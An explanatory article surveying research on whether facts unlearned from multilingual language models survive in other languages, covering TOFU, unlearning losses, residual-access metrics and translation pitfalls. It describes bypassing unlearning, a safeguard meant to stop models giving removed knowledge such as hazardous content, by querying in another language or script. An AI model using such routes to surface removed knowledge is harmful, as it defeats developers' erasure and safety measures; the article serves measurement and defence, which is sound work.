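# Cross-lingual leakage after unlearning in multilingual language models

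## What is unlearning, and why might a forgotten fact survive in another language?

Unlearning changes a trained language model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data, without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually do this with English examples, but most large models also handle other languages. Someone who gets no answer in English may still retrieve an unlearned fact by asking in another language, which is called cross-lingual leakage.

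*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a large set of fictional authors for testing unlearning methods. One of them, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer teaches a model this fact in English and later unlearns it using only the English question and answer, so that the model fails when asked in English. Whether it still answers correctly in Hindi depends on how it stored the fact and which part of that storage the English examples changed.

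### Why remove a fact, and why not retrain?

One motive for unlearning is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand deletion of their data, and Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, take that right to cover data held inside trained models. Maini and colleagues have in mind a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt that it makes sense to forget a former president or a pop star, who appears throughout the training data and is already in the public eye.

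Copyright is another reason for unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give the example of a model that reproduces text from the Harry Potter novels. Choi and colleagues give the example of *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorised in several languages.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge using samples of it, whereas a privacy request names the text to remove. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The appeal of unlearning is that a user who gets past the model's refusals cannot obtain knowledge the model no longer has. Output filters leave the knowledge in the model, and they give little protection once a user has the model's weights, as Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) note in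 *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*.

The clean way to make a model unlearn data is to retrain it without that data. Choi and colleagues call this computationally prohibitive for large models, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, add that it requires access to the full training set. A developer would also have to start over each time a new erasure request arrived. Researchers therefore use retraining mainly as a benchmark, doing it at small scale and measuring how closely a method that needs less computation matches the result.

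The forget set contains the examples whose content the model must forget, and the retain set contains those whose content it must keep. The reference model is trained without the forget set, so it shows how a model that never learned the fact behaves, including any lucky guesses. Papers on preference-based unlearning instead use "reference model" to mean the model just before unlearning. "Starting model" is a less confusing name for that.

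Languages can play three roles in unlearning. A learning language is one in which the model learned the fact, a source language is one in which developers supply forget examples, and a held-out language is one in which they test the fact but did not unlearn it. In the Montenegro example, English is both the learning and the source language, and Hindi is held out. Each role can also belong to a different language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) question models in Russian about facts learned in German and unlearned in Turkish. The question and the answer may also be in different languages, and such a pair of languages is called a route.

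### The training objectives

Most methods fine-tune the taught model a little further. One term in the objective pushes the forget examples out while another holds the rest in place. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, slightly simplified, the general form is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

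where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ for the forget and retain sets. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss $\ell_r$ counts against the forget loss $\ell_f$. For $\ell_r$ most researchers take the ordinary training loss, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, with $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the answer. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

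Gradient ascent simply runs training backwards, lowering the probability of the right answer:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

This loss has no lower bound, so the pressure to reduce it never weakens. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with gradient ascent alone soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds the retain loss as a counterweight. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example and weight the two equally ($\lambda = 1$):

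$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, puts a floor under the forget loss by comparing the model with the starting model, whose probabilities are $p_0$:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

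At the first step the ratio is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent, but it fades as the answer becomes less likely. NPO comes closer to gradient ascent as the constant $\beta$ gets smaller.

SimNPO drops the starting model and divides by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

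Fan and colleagues, who devised the method, normally set the margin $\gamma$ to zero. They criticised NPO for wasting optimisation effort on examples the model had barely memorised and for removing short answers less effectively than long ones.

Another family of methods gives the model something else to say. Maini and colleagues train it on the forget questions with "I don't know" in place of the true answer, in about a hundred wordings. Xiang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a preferred answer $y^+$, here the refusal, and a dispreferred one $y^-$, here the truth:

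$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses, up to a constant factor, the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss with the preferred answer removed. Maini and colleagues themselves raise the concern that a model can decline to answer and still retain the fact.

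Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. At one chosen layer it drives the activity $h_\theta(x)$ for forget examples towards a random direction $u$ of strength $c$, and ties the activity for retain examples to that of the starting model, $h_0(x)$:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\rVert^2$$

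Li and colleagues introduced RMU, which steers the model's internal representations along a random direction. Their related method, CUT, instead computes the direction from the difference between "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" prompts. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed that RMU's random steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which produces wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found RMU less effective at middle and later layers, which could matter a good deal if representations of different languages converge in the middle layers.

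None of these formulas refers to a language, so language matters only through the examples. In Xiang and colleagues' multilingual version of the objective, both the forget term and the retain term are averages over the source languages alone. An English-only run therefore has no penalty for the right answer in Hindi and no protection for Hindi answers about anything else, so any change in Hindi is a side effect of training on English.

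### TOFU and its translations

Much of the evidence on leakage comes from TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a dataset of 200 invented author profiles with 20 question-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write it, and they fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations beforehand. In an earlier draft of 50 authors, GPT-4 had placed most births between 1970 and 1980 and often used the words "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles.

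Because the authors are fictitious and absent from pretraining text, the model can learn facts about them only through fine-tuning on TOFU. This fine-tuning raised the overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The benchmark offers forget sets of 1, 5 and 10% of the authors (2, 10 and 20 people), with the remaining authors as the retain set. It also includes questions about real authors and world facts to test whether unlearning damages other knowledge. The design makes a reference model practical to train, since researchers need only repeat the fine-tuning without the forget authors.

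Teaching a model a fact in five passes over a small file is somewhat artificial. The model may well store that fact differently in its weights from one it learned in pretraining, from mentions scattered across years of web pages.

TOFU is in English, and several groups have translated it without changing the facts. Xiang and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to add four languages, chosen to separate language family from script. German shares both with English, Turkish only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used Google's translation service to translate it into nine other languages, including Hindi, and had people check the output. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) added Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, along with versions of the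 Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues covered the most, with 174 combinations of language and script, and also used a second benchmark, LUME.

A bad translation can look like forgetting, since a model may fail a garbled Hindi question even if it still knows the answer. Farashah and colleagues list translation quality among their limitations. Xiang and colleagues see an advantage in closely parallel machine translations, because differences in wording then cannot be mistaken for differences between languages. *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new dataset of 250 invented people in 12 languages, for which annotators compared each item with its translation back into English.

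### How a fact reaches a language in which nobody taught it

A model that learned a fact about Montenegro in English can answer a question about it in Hindi without having trained on the fact in Hindi. Hwang and colleagues call this cross-lingual spread "indirect acquisition", and distinguish it from direct acquisition, in which the model trained on the fact in the language of the question.

A forgotten fact can survive in another language because multilingual models represent sentences with similar meanings in partly similar ways, whatever their language. Lizzo and Heck point to mBERT, an early multilingual model that transferred skills between languages without having trained on paired translations. In Xiang and colleagues' summary of later research, such models process text in three stages. Early layers read the input in its own language and script. Middle layers represent meaning in a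 way that is largely independent of language, though it may lean towards the language that dominated pretraining, often English. Late layers turn the result into words in the output language.

Lizzo and Heck note that the overlap between languages is greater for some pairs than for others, and that each language also has components of its own.

On this account, the early layers turn the Hindi question about Montenegro into something like "this author, genre" in the middle layers. If English fine-tuning attached "historical fiction" there, the late layers can put it into Hindi. This process can fail at the input or the output, and it seems to fail more often at the output. Skow and colleagues compared models before and after teaching them in a single language. On average over three model families, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.82 when question and answer were both in the learning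 language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both were in another language. Xiang and colleagues saw the same weakness in generated answers. Their Qwen2.5-7B model, taught in English, scored 93 out of 100 on English questions and between 10 and 15 on questions in the other four languages, and part of those lower scores may come from guessing.

The three stages also suggest how a fact could survive unlearning. An English forget loss can fall because the model no longer recognises the English question, because the link between author and genre in the middle layers is lost, or because the late layers no longer produce the English answer. Only losing the middle link would reliably stop the model from giving the answer in Hindi too, and the formulas don't favour that change over the other two.

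### One learning language or several

Researchers have set up their experiments in two ways, and a surviving Hindi answer means something different in each.

If a model learned a fact only in English, it can answer in Hindi only because that knowledge transferred from English. If it can still answer in Hindi after unlearning with English examples, the unlearning must have left intact whatever the two languages share. However, this transfer is often weak even before unlearning, so a low Hindi score afterward can make the method look more effective than it is.

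If the model learned the fact in English and Hindi in parallel, it trained directly on the Hindi question and answer, so it starts out with strong recall in Hindi. If the Hindi answer survives unlearning in English, that may show only that the Hindi training left separate traces, which the English unlearning examples would not be expected to change.

| Study | Learning languages | Languages of the test |
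|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | ten in parallel | the same ten |
| Xiang and colleagues | one of five, or several jointly | the same five |
| Skow and colleagues, main benchmark | one of 27 | 174 language-script pairs |
| Skow and colleagues, choice of source languages | six in parallel | the same six |
| Hwang and colleagues | four in parallel | those four and four others |

"Held out" has two meanings here. Farashah and colleagues count Hindi as held out after unlearning in English, even though the model had learned every fact in Hindi too. Hwang and colleagues use the term for languages in which the target facts were neither taught nor unlearned.

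Both situations have real-world counterparts. A private person mentioned in one English article resembles the first, and *The Little Prince* in a dozen translations resembles the second. Choi and colleagues instead used models straight from pretraining and tested general facts and sentences, so nobody knows in which languages the models were trained on that material. This case is the closest to a real erasure request and also the hardest to interpret.

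## How can one tell whether a fact is still there in another language?

If a developer makes a model unlearn Carmen Montenegro's genre in English and then asks about it in Hindi, a right answer could be a lucky guess, and a wrong one could come from a model that couldn't answer in Hindi even before unlearning. To tell these cases apart, researchers also ask the Hindi question of the taught model before unlearning and of the reference model, which was never trained on the fact.

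### Residual access

Skow and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, residual access:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{reference}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. To measure it, researchers feed in the question and then the correct answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and record the probability the model assigns to each answer token. They adjust for length, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long, and average over questions. An $R$ of 0 means the unlearned model does no better than one that never learned the fact, and an $R$ of 1 means unlearning changed nothing.

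Here are some invented scores for a fact that a model learned and unlearned in English:

| Language | Taught | Reference | Unlearned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 |

Unlearning removed 95% of the access in English but only half of it in Swahili. One could not tell this from the final Swahili score of 0.35 alone. If the taught model had scored 0.36 in Swahili instead of 0.60, the same final score would give an $R$ of 0.96, and unlearning would have removed almost none of the access in Swahili.

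$R$ can also fall below zero. A Swahili score of 0.05 gives −0.10, which means the model now assigns the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it. This is called over-suppression. Negative values cancel positive ones in an average, so a good mean can hide a language in which the fact is still accessible. When Skow and colleagues unlearned with gradient difference and tested with both question and answer in another language, mean removal was 110.5%, yet the worst language still kept 26% of its access on average. They report the worst case alongside the mean.

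### When there was little to forget

The formula is unreliable in languages where the taught model scores only slightly higher than the reference model. Suppose that in Wolof the taught model scores 0.12 and the reference model 0.10. An unlearned score of 0.11 then gives an $R$ of 0.50, the same as in the Swahili example, while 0.13 gives 1.50 and 0.09 gives −0.50. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise, changes $R$ by 0.50 in Wolof but only 0.02 in Swahili.

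When Skow and colleagues rank languages by how much access remains, they therefore count only cases where the taught model scores at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the reference model. This threshold is fairly low, since an error of 0.01 can move $R$ by 0.20 when the gap is only 0.05, but it still excludes many languages. When the question and answer were both in another language, 36 to 117 of the 173 alternatives qualified, depending on the model and the language in which it had learned the facts. Leakage figures for such cases describe only the languages to which the facts had transferred before unlearning.

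Xiang and colleagues report how many points the taught model's score fell after unlearning, rather than a ratio. Their Qwen2.5-7B model, taught and unlearned in English, lost 90 of its 93 points on English questions and 7 of its 11 points on German ones. The German drop is much smaller in points, but it is almost two-thirds of the German score before unlearning. In Chinese the model lost 4 of 14 points with a margin of error of 5, so it is unclear whether it forgot anything.

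### Comparing methods at the same amount of forgetting

The strength of unlearning also affects how much leakage a study finds. A method that runs longer than another may leave less of the fact in Swahili only because it has done more damage throughout the model. If a method stops early, it may seem to preserve the model's other knowledge when the model has hardly begun to forget.

Skow and colleagues deal with this by stopping every run at the same point. At frequent checkpoints, they measure progress in each source language, which is the share of the gap between the taught and reference models that unlearning has closed. They keep the first checkpoint at which progress averages at least 0.95 over the source languages and is at least 0.90 in each. In the example above, with English as the only source language, the run would stop at a score of 0.14. When there are several source languages,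 the 0.90 minimum prevents a method from passing by over-suppressing one language and neglecting another. Without it, progress of 1.05 in English could make up for 0.85 in Arabic.

For μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues match methods on retained knowledge instead. They tune each method until the model gives the retain answers about 90% of the probability the taught model gave them. This is a fair way to hold collateral damage equal, but it lets the amount of forgetting vary. When the task was to forget 5% of the people, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the forget answers in Gemma3-12B only from 1.00 to 0.87 in the source languages, and from 0.51 to 0.50 in held-out ones. The model forgot too little in the source languages for this result to show whether forgetting crosses languages.

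### What counts as a right answer

Answer probability takes little compute to measure, and it can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output. However, it covers only one wording of the answer and is only loosely related to what the model writes. In μ²-Bench, a mean probability of about 0.5 on the forget answers went with 83% correct answers in one run (Gemma3-12B with NPO) and 16% in another (Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent). One reason is that the probability of a right answer can fall sharply and still be higher than that of any other answer. Another is that the answers there follow templates such as "…'s favorite animal is the …", so the average includes many words that aren't part of the fact.

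Most other measures are based on the text the model generates. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, applied several of them to the same answers. They invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as job, religion and birthday. They wrote a question about each attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, which gave 1,400 question-answer pairs. They trained Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained mostly on English, and the more multilingual Qwen2 7B on all the pairs until both models recalled them almost perfectly. Then they unlearned some of the people in English only, with gradient ascent and with gradient difference.

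After gradient difference, Llama 2's answers to the English forget questions scored 0.36 on exact match, 0.87 on ROUGE-L and 0.43 when ChatGPT judged whether they contained the right information. ROUGE-L measures word overlap, using the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If the correct answer is "This person works as a pilot" and the model writes "This person works as an accountant", four of the six words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.67. Someone who saw only the ROUGE-L score would think the model had forgotten almost nothing.

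Overlap scores are also hard to compare between languages. In Chinese, each model's ROUGE-L score was identical to its exact-match score, probably because Chinese has no spaces between words and the software treated each sentence as a single word.

Xiang and colleagues prefer an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They apply it to the generated answer and the true one, so paraphrases and correct answers in another language also count as leakage. A single verdict per answer works well for a genre or a birthplace, but less well for an answer with several details, because the unlearned model may reveal only some of them.

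Skow and colleagues use a judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, to split the true answer into separate facts and label each as fully, partly or not at all disclosed by the tested model. The judge also flags gibberish and answers in the wrong language, but still counts any disclosure they contain. On 192 facts, its labels matched a human rater's 82% of the time. Agreement was 95% for full leakage and lower for partial leakage. The judge's rate of full or partial disclosure was 11 points below the human's, so rates based on this judge are probably somewhat too low.

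Judges may also be weaker in languages with little training text. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a translation model to put both the model's answer and the correct answer into English before GPT-4o-mini compares them. The judge then doesn't have to read Tamil or Albanian, but a correct answer that is badly translated will count as forgetting.

TOFU's own measure uses the Truth Ratio, which compares the probability of several wrong answers to a question with that of a reworded right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios could come from the same distribution as the reference model's, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as forgotten. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that the result depended on the language and even the script of the test. After unlearning in English,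 Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script.

A failure on this test does not show whether the model is leaking or over-suppressing. In Lizzo and Heck's English runs, gradient ascent destroyed Llama 3's usefulness entirely and produced a p-value of about $10^{-22}$, compared with $10^{-15}$ before unlearning. The resulting model was very different from the reference model, but it wasn't leaking. $R$ distinguishes the two cases because it is positive for leakage and negative for over-suppression.

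### Answers in the wrong language

With Qwen2, the measures used by Hwang and colleagues in 2025 disagreed completely. These are its scores on the forget questions after gradient difference in English:

| Language of the question | Exact match | ROUGE-L | ChatGPT as judge | Text in another language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 100 |
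| Russian | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

Exact match and ROUGE-L can count a fact as forgotten when the model has only answered in another language. After unlearning in English, scores on both metrics fell to almost zero in four languages. They fell to almost zero on the retain set too, which showed that the model had not simply forgotten the targeted facts. It was answering nearly everything in Chinese. When asked in German about Melanie Ball's education, it correctly replied in Chinese that this person had graduated from high school. Word overlap counts this answer as forgotten because it shares no words with the correct answer in German.

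Hwang and colleagues devised the N-Mix score to measure the switch. They cut each answer into overlapping runs of three to six units, pass each run to a language detector, and calculate the percentage of runs identified as a language other than the question's. The score, shown in the last column of the table, averaged 79 for Qwen2 and 0.3 for Llama 2. In a second experiment with English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, Llama 3.1 8B answered English questions in Spanish, with a score of 99, but mostly answered the other questions in the language they were asked in.

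They attribute the switch to the forget loss, which penalises only English words, so a model with closely aligned languages can satisfy it by saying the same thing in Chinese. Several results fit this explanation. The switch did not occur when they taught and unlearned Qwen2 in English alone, and it almost disappeared when they unlearned in all five languages. By their measure of similarity, Chinese was also closest to English in Qwen2, and Spanish was closest in Llama 3.1. But Spanish led German by only 0.94 to 0.93, and the explanation doesn't account for why questions in German and Russian also get Chinese answers. It also doesn't account for why the model stopped answering English retain questions in English under gradient difference, which has a retain term that rewards those answers.

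The experiment is also small. Every exact-match and judge score on the forget questions is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests a forget set of two people with seven questions each. The judge's scores should also be compared with random guessing. The study's lists contain only two genders, three religions and three levels of education, so a model that picked values at random would get about 20% right. Qwen2's average judge score of 0.50 is well above that, but not all of it comes from memory.

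Such complete switching may be specific to this setup. When Skow and colleagues taught six languages and unlearned in three of them with SimNPO, their judge classified 7 to 13% of answers as being in the wrong language.

Sometimes only the key word in an answer changes language. In an example from μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues ask in English about a person's biggest fear. The taught model completes the phrase "fear of" with "wolves". After unlearning, its most probable next word is "lobos", Spanish for wolves. English was a held-out language in this run, and Spanish was neither taught nor tested.

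Automatic measures fail on such code-mixed answers in a different way than on answers entirely in Chinese. ROUGE-L stays high because all the words but one match, but it would be just as high for a wrong answer such as "spiders". Answer probability falls because "wolves" has become less likely, which wrongly indicates forgetting. An entailment model or a judge can detect that the fact is still there, provided that it can process both languages.

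### Scoring a fact over all languages at once

All these measures treat each language separately. If a model forgets half the facts in German and the other half in Hindi, the score in each language is 50%, yet a user who tries both languages can still obtain every fact. For *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues therefore devised two scores that follow each fact across languages. The first step is a forgetting score for each fact $i$ over the set of languages $L$:

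$$S_i = 1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}s_{i,\ell}$$

Here $s_{i,\ell}$ is either the answer probability in language $\ell$ or the judge's verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Take three facts to forget and three to keep, with verdicts in three languages:

| Fact | English | German | Hindi | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forget) | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| B (forget) | wrong | wrong | right | 2/3 |
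| C (forget) | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| D (keep) | right | right | right | 0 |
| E (keep) | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| F (keep) | right | wrong | wrong | 2/3 |

The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures how well the forgetting scores separate the facts to forget from the facts to keep. Its main version, KSS-ROC, is the chance that a random fact to forget scores higher than a random fact to keep, with ties counting half. A scores higher than all three facts to keep, B scores higher than two and ties with one, and C scores higher than one, ties with one and scores lower than one. KSS-ROC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78. A test in English alone would have given a perfect 1.00.

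A second version, KSS-PR, uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive when there are few facts to forget. With 1% of 200 people in the forget set and 19 questions about each, there are 38 facts to forget and 3,762 to keep. If 5% of the facts to keep look forgotten, they outnumber the facts to forget five to one. This happened when Hwang and colleagues unlearned by pruning (deleting parts of the network). In the languages used for unlearning, pruning scored 0.91 on KSS-ROC and 0.12 on KSS-PR, while NPO scored 0.99 and 0.88.

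The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) takes the facts that a model has forgotten in one language and measures the average share that it still answers correctly in each of the other languages. In the example, the model fails on A, B and C in English. It still answers one of them in German and two in Hindi, so the KPS from English is the average of 1/3 and 2/3, or 0.50. In Hindi the model has forgotten only A, which it has also forgotten in the other languages, so the KPS from Hindi is 0, though this score is based on a single fact.

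Neither score accounts for whether the model ever knew the fact in a given language. If a model could never answer anything in Afrikaans, every fact gets the same forgetting score there and KSS-ROC is 0.5, which looks like failed unlearning. KPS errs in the opposite direction, because a fact that never reached Afrikaans cannot persist there. Hwang and colleagues found that KPS after NPO, with 1% of people to forget, averaged 0.10 into held-out languages and 0.15 into the other taught ones. The held-out average may be lower simply because less knowledge had reached those languages. KSS also measures only how answers rank, so it can be perfect even if the model still gives every forget answer a probability of 0.90, as long as all the retain answers score higher. In μ²-Bench, the same group compares KSS with that of a reference model, which helps with the first problem.

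### Changing the question, the answer or only the wording

A tester who asks about Montenegro in Hindi can look for the answer in English or in Hindi. Models taught in one language can understand questions in another language much better than they can answer in it.

The two kinds of route can give quite different estimates of leakage. After RMU, Skow and colleagues found that 9% of access remained when only the question's language changed, and 37% when the answer's language changed too. A study that reports only one of these has tested only part of what a user could do, since anyone can write in Hindi and request an answer in English.

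A fact unlearned in one script can still be retrieved in another, even when the language is the same. Skow and colleagues unlearned the genre of another fictional author, Kalkidan Abera, using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers in Hindi script. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for the question in Latin letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in Hindi script.

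A small change of wording within English can also affect the result, which raises a problem for the whole idea of cross-lingual leakage. After unlearning, the right answer still had a probability of 0.62 when a question asked for the full name of an author born in Baku on a certain date. The probability was 0.83 when the question began with "Tell me" and put the place before the date. A Hindi translation changes the wording as well as the language, so a study that compares it with the exact English forget question may attribute to language what is partly a failure of unlearning to generalise to any new phrasing. Comparing the translation with an English paraphrase would be fairer.

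### Translation errors

A bad translation can make a known fact look forgotten. Unlike raw scores after unlearning, $R$ partly protects against this error because the taught model gets the same garbled question. The taught model's score will also be low, and the language may be excluded under the eligibility thresholds.

Errors can also create false leakage. While building μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues caught a Chinese question that asked about a person's biggest fear "of death", which gave away the answer. They also caught a German sentence in which a childhood kite became a dragon when translated back into English, because *Drachen* can mean either. When a study teaches a model the same fact in several languages, a mistranslated item may teach a different fact. Unlearning the English version would then leave that different fact intact, which would look like leakage.

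Researchers check their translations in different ways. Fluent bilingual reviewers examined 400 random items per language from Lizzo and Heck's translated TOFU and passed between 93% (Chinese in Latin letters) and 99% (Italian). They passed 96.5% of the items in native-script Hindi and 94% in Hindi in Latin letters, so poor translation is unlikely to explain why only the native-script version failed the forgetting test. Hwang and colleagues checked μ²-Bench by back-translation and had no native speakers read the translations. Back-translation can miss awkward phrasing, since a good translation program may turn a clumsy sentence into fluent English.

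Skow and colleagues covered 174 combinations of language and script, so they had to rely mainly on automatic checks. They ruled out teaching the model in four languages, including Fon and Dyula, that did unusually badly on at least two measures, but did not otherwise exclude them. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed the back-translation step or came back malformed. Nearly all the languages they flagged were low-resource, so their leakage figures are least certain for the languages that earlier studies mostly left out.

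How names are written also matters. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues left personal names in English in every language so that the model would recognise the same person. Skow and colleagues' Hindi example spells the author's name in Hindi script. When a Hindi question has the name in Latin letters, it shares that string of characters with the English forget examples, which may help both the fact and its forgetting transfer between languages.

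## How much of a fact survives in languages where it was not unlearned?

When a model has learned a fact in one language, unlearning it in that language usually removes most of the model's access to it in other languages, but rarely all of it in every language. In the broadest test so far, models kept between a quarter and three-quarters of their access in the language that leaked most, depending on the unlearning method. Other studies report results ranging from almost no leakage to leakage in more than half of all answers. Much of this variation comes from how well the models could recall the facts in the other languages before unlearning.

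### False news in nine languages

Lu and Koehn (2024) made one of the first measurements by planting false news in Llama3-8B in one language and looking for it in others. Their paper is *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, and the conference version is *Learn and Unlearn* (2025).

They imitated a developer whose filters catch false reports in English training text but miss them in other languages. They took 100 real news stories, added a false claim to each, and had GPT-4o write 100 true and 20 false articles per story. One false claim was that artworks at New York's Museum of Modern Art contained hidden messages meant to influence visitors' behaviour. They machine-translated the false articles into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource ones (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian). They then trained nine copies of the model, each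 on the true articles in English and the false ones in a single language, either English or one of the other eight.

Lu and Koehn asked each copy 100 questions about the false claims in all nine languages and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers repeated the claims. A tenth copy, trained only on true news, gave almost no false answers and serves as the reference model.

The claims spread to other languages, but unevenly. When asked in the learning language, the models repeated at least 60 of the 100 claims. When the learning language and the language of the question were both high-resource, the count was often above 40. The model that learned the claims in Hausa repeated 82 of them in Hausa and at most 11 in any other language. (Elsewhere the paper puts the count for English questions at 20 or more for every learning language, which doesn't fit the Hausa figure.)

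They then unlearned the claims with gradient difference. The forget examples were newly written articles, so the model had to forget the claim and not just the wording of the training text. A run stopped early if answers about true news got more than 20% worse. For claims learned in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. For claims learned in the other eight languages, the change in false answers depended heavily on the source language:

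| Source language | English questions | Questions in the learning language | Other high-resource languages | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | smaller drop, sometimes a rise |
| The learning language | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| English and the learning language | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed | nearly all removed |

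After unlearning, 90% of the false answers disappeared in English, but only 55% disappeared in the language in which the model had learned them. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this difference. The 55% drop came early in the run, and longer training did not remove the rest.

To find out why English alone was not enough, Lu and Koehn checked which language the models replied in before unlearning. When asked about the false claims in a high-resource language, the models often replied in English or in the language of the question, but when asked in a low-resource language, they often replied in the learning language. Lu and Koehn infer that questions in high-resource languages draw on knowledge that has transferred between languages, while questions in low-resource languages draw on knowledge still tied to the original text. If so, forget examples in English would suppress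 the transferred knowledge but miss the original, and forget examples in the learning language would do the reverse. This explanation fits the table, but it is based on the models' replies and not on their internal activity.

The rise in false answers after unlearning in 20 unrelated languages is harder to interpret. Lu and Koehn think that unlearning pushed the claims out of those languages and into others. But the percentages are relative, so a rise of 117% could mean going from 10 false answers to 22. Their remedy also requires the developer to know which language the model learned a fact in, which is seldom possible for facts from pretraining.

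### One learning language and 173 others

Later studies that unlearned in English and tested in translation also typically found limited transfer, according to Lizzo and Heck. Most of these studies covered ten languages or fewer. The main current evidence is much broader and comes from the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, a benchmark that Skow and colleagues released in September 2026. A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, which here include the learning language, the source language, the languages of the question and the answer, and the wording.

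The researchers used three fairly small models: Tiny Aya Global, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They taught the facts to a separate copy of each model in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 taught models, and trained a reference model for each. They then used SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to make each taught model unlearn 10% of the TOFU authors in the language it was taught in. They tested the resulting 243 models in the other 173 combinations of language and script. Of the benchmark's 174 combinations, 101 are low-resource.

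The first three columns of figures show the average percentage of access removed, where 100% matches the reference model:

| Method | Source language | Only the question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
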